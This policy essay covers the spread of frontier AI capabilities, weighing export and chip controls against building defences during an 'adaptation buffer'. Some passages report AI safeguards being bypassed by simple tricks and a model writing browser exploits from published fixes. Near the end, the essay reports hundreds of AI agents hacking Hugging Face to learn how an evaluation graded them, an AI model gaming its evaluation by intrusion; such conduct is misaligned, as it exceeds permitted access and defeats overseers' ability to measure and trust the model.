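Many arguments about the spread of AI draw conclusions about one actor from the progress of another. A common example is "China will catch up, so terrorists will have it." If China caught up, a Chinese company would have the model. Terrorists would benefit only if the company published the weights or sold access carelessly, and if they could turn the model's help into harm. Publication is realistic, since Moonshot published K3, but Moonshot chose to do so and catching up did not require it. Keeping China behind would not prevent this kind of spread either, because an American company could publish a model just as useful to terrorists.

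Only a handful of companies could have trained K3, but anyone with a few dollars can use it. Counting the companies able to train frontier models is therefore a good way to judge who will lead the industry, but a very poor way to estimate how many people might misuse its products.

An actor with more servers can get more work out of the same model, so leaders can keep an advantage even when anyone can download a strong model, though some conclude otherwise. The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic reportedly pays under one contract would rent about 25,000 pairs of servers like the pair that runs K3. The extra copies add little when a job needs only one good answer, but when the job is to search millions of programs for flaws, an actor with 25,000 pairs can finish in a day what would take a group with one pair 68 years.

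## Controlling chips, weights and knowledge

Terrorists who want help from a strong AI model need either access to a model that somebody else runs or a copy of its weights and the chips to run it. Governments can try to control all three. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, with methods used to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They don't expect the same methods to stop China. Against a rival superpower they rely on deterrence, in which each country knows that the other would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one side dominance.

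### The proposal

The first part, compute security, would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report when they resell or move the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there.

The chips could also report their own location. A chip would reply to a signal from a known landmark, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes a time $t$ to come back shows that the chip is no further away than

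$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer. A chip that failed the check could switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features would only reduce smuggling.

Information security means protecting weights and research ideas from theft. Companies would vet their staff and limit access to the weights, and governments would warn them about hackers and risky employees. The aim is to withstand well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to leak a model on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.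 Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The third part, AI security, covers models that the public can use. Developers would filter questions and answers, check customers' identities, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. A verified virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing developers would work, because good practice changes every year. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause great harm.

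Supporters of such controls argue that dangerous capabilities will spread by default unless states act. As costs fall, more organisations can build a dangerous model, and the capability can spread if just one of them publishes the model or has it stolen. A government might be able to guard four companies but would find it much harder to guard forty start-ups.

Supporters also think great powers share an interest in preventing this, since neither America nor China gains if terrorists can make a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which America helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. They hope China will guard its AI chips if America does. But Nunn–Lugar helped Russia look after material it already had, whereas American chip rules limit what China can buy. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that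 a chip-tracking system was meant to hold their country back.

### What each control can reach

| Control | Acts on | Mainly slows | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Sale and location of advanced chips | States and companies that want to train large models | A group needs only a few chips, or rents them |
| Weight security | Theft of unpublished weights | Criminals, terrorists and weaker states | The developer publishes, or a follower trains an equal model |
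| Limits on publication | New open-weight releases | Everyone who cannot train a comparable model | Copies already exist, or a publisher answers to another government |
| Safeguards and identity checks | Use of hosted models | Novices and customers the developer can identify | Users have false identities or their own copy of a model |
| Secrecy about methods | Papers, code and staff | Followers training their own models | Others rediscover the method, or staff change jobs |

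Chip controls work best against actors that need a lot of chips. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and controls limit smugglers to one in every 100,000. The 100 smuggled chips would be a thousandth of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster, but they could run six copies of Kimi K3. Tracking a chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting it, so cloud companies would also have to check their customers.

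Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting compute would greatly limit rogue actors, because a model's training compute and its test performance have a correlation of over 95%. This is a good reason to think a terrorist group could not train a strong model, but it does not apply to a group that downloads one, because someone else has already supplied the training compute.

The same controls have more effect against a state, but they don't by themselves determine whether it acquires frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that they limit Chinese companies' compute, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models by using its chips more efficiently. According to Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, which is consistent with China's long struggle to build a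 lithography machine.

Weights can be controlled only until they are published. The United States wrote this limit into a January 2025 rule, which covered certain closed models and excluded any whose weights were public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are out. It adds that the Commerce Department isn't currently enforcing the rule even for closed models.

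Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Based on the evidence in earlier sections, the most promising are chipmaking machines, large chip orders and unpublished weights, all of which come before a model's release.

Controls on knowledge work only if the knowledge is secret or unwritten. Leading developers already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government would add little by ordering them to. It could restrict where researchers work, but that would hurt its own companies, which rely on foreign staff.

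Governments have also tried to control dangerous knowledge that is already public. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The final version applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan.

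### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Frontier training needs advanced chips, which very few companies can make. This matters for the comparison with nuclear controls, because AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Critics' main objection to the comparison is that AI has nothing like enriched uranium, which is too strong a claim for frontier training. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) is otherwise sceptical of the comparison but agrees that governments can control compute.

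Chips differ from uranium once a model has been trained. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but a developer needs a huge number of chips only once, to train a model it can then copy. A cartel with perfect control of chips would limit how many groups could train such a model, but one careless member could still let everyone else get a copy.

Nuclear inspectors can also enforce a distinction between civilian and weapons uses. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries based on this distinction. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, which blurs the distinction, but an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is. No such measurement separates a model that helps chemists find medicines from one that helps a terrorist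 make a poison.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose letting verified scientists ask questions that other users can't. This is sensible for a hosted model, but somebody who has downloaded a model doesn't have to pass any check.

Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI than who has it. They cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi that their countries would not steal intellectual property by hacking, although both countries kept the ability to do so. Such agreements can bind only governments, so they offer little protection against the terrorists who most worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

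AI Frontiers objects that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, the spread of older models matters less, and a government could concentrate on controlling the newest. This is a fair point about economic and military competition, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, because a model good enough to help make a pathogen will still be good enough three years later.

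Kapoor and Narayanan object that controls would have to become increasingly intrusive, like the uranium inspections in Toner's thought experiment. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 140 after six years, and inspectors would have to watch university departments. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, and whether they would ban open weights, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers' travel.

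A government could limit the intrusion by controlling only a few capabilities, such as expert virology, and by dropping a control once its burdens outweighed the benefit of the remaining delay. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed ban on publishing models with expert virology skills is narrow in this way, but their proposed chip licensing is broader because a chip can train any kind of model.

Controls that limit strong models to a few actors also give those actors a lot of power. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese open models on national security grounds, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce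 Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Both sides had commercial reasons for their views, so their arguments need careful checking, but those motives don't make the arguments wrong.

Government control carries a greater danger, since a state that alone had the strongest AI could use it against its own citizens. Some supporters of nonproliferation accept this risk because they consider it smaller than the risk from cheap weapons of mass destruction. They would reduce it by dividing authority over the most powerful systems among many people, so that no small group could misuse them. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement for AI.

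### When the United States tried to control cryptography

Opponents of controls have their own precedent in cryptography. For about thirty years after the Second World War, governments had strong encryption almost to themselves, because it required expensive machines and experts who worked in secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but four years later three researchers at MIT independently invented the same method, now called RSA, and published it.

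When RSA was published, few people had computers fast enough to use it, but by the early 1990s many did. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon went abroad. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so the government investigated Zimmermann under the Arms Export Control Act, but it never charged him. Protesters mocked the rules by wearing T-shirts printed with the code for RSA.

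Companies could still export weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. There are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, such keys, and in January 1997 a graduate student using about 250 networked computers found the right one in three and a half hours. The rules therefore left American companies selling products that a student could break, while foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption. Court rulings and executive branch decisions had removed most of the controls by 2000, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

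The controls on cryptography failed once the method was public, ordinary computers could run it and companies wanted to sell it. All three conditions hold for a published AI model. They don't hold for training a frontier model, because one programmer could write PGP but nobody can train the next Kimi on a home computer. Cryptography is a good guide to what happens after a model is published, but nuclear weapons are a better guide to the years before, when the capability still depends on equipment that few can buy.

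The consequences of failure also differ. Encryption mainly protects people, so most people benefited when the controls on it collapsed. If an AI model helps attackers more than defenders, its spread could do great harm.

The legal fight over encryption may also repeat itself with model weights. American courts treated encryption code as speech in some rulings against the government. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech too, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they are.

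### Hosted and open models in American policy

In 2026 the American government restricted closed models but not open ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The weights had never left the country, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

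The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got the safeguards in return. The order showed that a government can end all access to a hosted model almost at once, which it could not have done if Anthropic had published the weights.

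The open model Kimi K3 prompted American officials in July to consider sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked similar ideas before. This time, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, Lawfare reported.

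The administration backed off. It chose to defend open models while treating covert, large-scale distillation as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List, the trade blacklist, over distillation. It responded more mildly, Zhou writes, with bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

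In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that developing more open models in America was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). More American open models might win customers back from Moonshot, but they would be counterproductive as a defence against terrorists, who can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

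### The August testing framework

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. It applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and companies submit them voluntarily, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). American open-weight models are exempt, though they might face review later if their abilities jump. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to Fung's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* (2026).

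The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and complains that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

The exemption is backwards, because testing before release matters much more for open models than for closed ones. If testers find a problem after release, a closed model's developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, but an open model's developer can't. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting them from risk review.

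The exemption is partly defensible because open models usually trail closed ones, so testers will often have seen a similar capability in a closed model months earlier. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. But testing a closed model doesn't show what people could do with an open one after removing its safeguards.

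Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thinks the Trump administration seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

### China's draft controls

Several of the best open models come from China, so the Chinese government's policy may affect their spread more than any US policy. In July President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into this, because the same speech also called for security and control, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

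In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

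The draft therefore reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published model. Its effect on future releases will depend on how often officials refuse licences. Moonshot can carry on as before if they approve nearly everything, but refusals could set the best open models back by months.

### When developers hold models back

A developer can also withhold a model without a government order, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Meta does with Muse Wonder. Withholding happens before release, while the model can still be controlled, and it requires no inspectors.

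But the developer gives up revenue, and it can withhold only its own models. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Anthropic's restraint still kept one very capable model away from criminals, and OpenAI could monitor its own customers and block abuse. Neither company could stop a third from publishing a similar model.

Voluntary restraint is most stable when all the developers that have reached a capability agree that it is dangerous. Agreement is easiest at first, when there may be only two or three of these developers. Each later developer has less reason to hold back, because refusing to sell what others already sell costs it money and protects almost nobody.

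## Using the delay to build defences

Developers can withhold a dangerous model for some months, but probably not permanently. Toner thinks governments should plan around this delay, or adaptation buffer, instead of trying to prevent a capability from ever spreading.

The buffer starts when somebody can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous skill, which may be before any model has it. It ends when the skill becomes widely available. If testers conclude in January that models will have a skill by July, and the first downloadable model with that skill appears the following January, defenders have twelve months to prepare.

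One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay wide availability, and Toner supports limited measures that do this. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that an American executive order of June 2026 provides for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days. The other way is to forecast earlier, for example by measuring in trials how much a model helps people with dangerous work.

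A month gained from an earlier forecast is sometimes less useful than a month of delay, because some defences require access to the model itself. A government can stockpile masks based on a forecast, but defenders can't use a model to search software for flaws until that model exists.

### Reducing the harm that spread does

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how to reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given set of people. It divides the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. If terrorists might hack a power grid, avoidance means making an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements between governments to track and prosecute hackers. Defence makes attempts fail, mainly by finding and fixing flaws first. Remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds, through backup power for hospitals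 and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

If attackers make $N$ attempts, a fraction $p$ succeed and each success does damage $D$, the expected harm is

$$H = N \times p \times D.$$

Halving each of the three cuts the harm by seven-eighths, so no single measure has to work very well. If one fails completely, the other two still cut the harm by three-quarters.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or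 bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject every such measure, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

Their best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems and could test them thoroughly. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer mostly finds flaws, while a model such as GLM-5.3 can also write the attack that exploits them.

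Kapoor and Narayanan also admit a weakness in their proposal. Resilience needs work from schools, hospitals, power companies and small government agencies, as well as money and coordination from a federal government that does not have a strong record of providing either. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, which makes restriction tempting even where resilience would work better.

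### The race to install fixes

AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, and describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. For the delay to help, defenders have to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write and ship a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

A person who finds a serious flaw customarily gives the maker up to 90 days to release a fix before making the flaw public (The Decoder, *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*). The time users take to install the fix varies much more. A browser usually updates itself, but a hospital may have to check that an update won't break its equipment, then find a time to switch the machines off. In September 2026, American government agencies had an official deadline of three days to fix a flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software, that hackers were already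 exploiting (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). That deadline doesn't show how long the agencies took, and most organisations don't have one.

A simple example shows how much a few months matter. Suppose an open model matches the frontier after a lag of $L$ months, defenders take $f$ months to find a flaw, and the maker takes three months to ship a fix. After that, half of the machines still exposed get the fix each month. The share still exposed when the open model arrives is

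$$u = 2^{-(L - f - 3)},$$

or all of them if the fix has not shipped by then.

| Defenders find the flaw | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 6% |
| After 2 months | 100% | 25% |

The installation rate is invented, and real organisations vary widely. If half of the exposed machines got the fix each week instead of each month, only 5% would still be exposed after a four-month lag, assuming defenders found the flaw immediately. Faster installation can therefore help as much as several extra months of delay.

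Attackers can also use a published security fix to locate the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether an open model, GLM-5.3, could build attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting the attacker's web page.

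The $1,000 does not include the cost of the earlier work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and early tests, so a criminal starting from nothing might pay much more for the first attack than for later ones. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without success, but warn that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

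Mozilla and Google both ship browser updates every week, which is slow compared with 12 hours. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build full attacks from 8 of 21 recent fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public.

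### What defenders did with early access

Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview before criminals had anything similar. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reported that the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and that Mozilla had sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

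The organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, together found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but fixing them was much slower. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a newsletter, reported that under 1% had been fixed by late May. If that is right, software makers would have had to fix more than 3,000 a month to finish by August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3.

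Maintainers outside the programme were overwhelmed too. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the free file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that about three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at, and that getting an official number for a flaw, which organisations use to track fixes, now took three to four weeks instead of two or three days. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

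The head start on Mythos Preview's skills lasted about five months at most. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and Epoch AI's estimate that the model trails by six to seven months suggests that it did not fully match Mythos Preview. Attackers don't need a model that does, though. In the month the previous version, GLM-5.2, came out, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

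People disagree about how much harm the head start prevented. *Monday AI Radar 21* includes an estimate that publishing Mythos's weights in the spring would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, possibly a trillion. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even then, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release.

A run of serious disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". They included two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a great many websites. PHP's developers had to schedule emergency fixes after details leaked (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026)). Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

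GLM-5.3 is a poor test of Lambert's claim, because defenders had already spent four months using Mythos Preview to fix flaws. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, criminals could have used them against hundreds of Firefox bugs that Mozilla had not yet fixed. But the absence of a catastrophe does not show that early access prevented one. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, as Lambert points out, and criminals may have been slow to start using GLM-5.3.

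### Why biology needs more time

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly eleven months later. That was unusually fast, helped by years of research into related viruses, but it was still longer than open models' lag in cyber skills. Vaccinating most people took many more months. AISI warns against assuming that its cyber figures apply to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

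Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is no expert and offers these only as examples. Researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades, but regulators have not approved one. A delay that began only when a dangerous model appeared would be of little use for such a long project.

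Forecasting therefore matters more in biology than in software. In early 2025, Toner argued that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. A government that acted at once would have had nearly two years to prepare by the end of 2026. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices, which suggests that the warning may have come early. When defences take years to build, wasting some money because a warning came early is better than leaving people unprotected because it came late.

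Some biological defences are quicker to put in place. Companies that make DNA to order can check what each customer is buying, and governments can require them to do so without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Kapoor and Narayanan favour such measures, which also work against attackers who don't use AI.

### Why a temporary brake helps

A lack of tacit knowledge delays a skilled team with chips from using a new method by between a few weeks and six months, which is little help to someone who wants to restrict a capability permanently.

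The same months of delay can make a large difference to defenders. In the software flaw example, each extra month after the fix ships halves the share of machines still exposed. The delay also requires no new state powers, and it recurs with each new capability.

But defenders can't count on the brake alone to provide a buffer, because it does little to slow people who can download a model.

Toner suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation want much the same thing as she does. When she presses them, they often just want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a lasting nonproliferation regime, so a temporary delay would help them much less.

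### When the buffer fails

If AI advances very fast, there may be no usable buffer. Suppose each new danger takes two years to prepare for. A government will be preparing for two dangers at any time if a new one appears every year, and for eight if one appears every three months. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years along with economic and political turmoil.

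General defences reduce this problem somewhat. Backup power, for example, helps a hospital whatever caused the blackout. Defenders can also use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but a better model can't make a hospital install its updates. Faster progress would not obviously favour permanent restriction either, because a dangerous capability would become cheap sooner.

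A buffer can also close without a new release if somebody finds a way to get more out of a model that people have already downloaded. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's success partly to more capable models and partly to much better techniques for using them. Attackers can improve their techniques too. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A cautious defender would therefore plan for a shorter buffer than the measured lag.

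Toner does not claim that her approach works against loss of control, in which AI systems themselves act against people's wishes. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents belonged to a leading developer, so the incident did not depend on capability spreading. An adaptation buffer exists because the leading developer has a capability before attackers do, so there was no buffer in this case, where the developer's own models were the attackers.

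Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one kind of loss of control, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for such decisions, auditing them, and removing AI systems that decide badly. These measures work only if people can still overrule the systems. Toner worries about machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adapting as problems arise would work against them.
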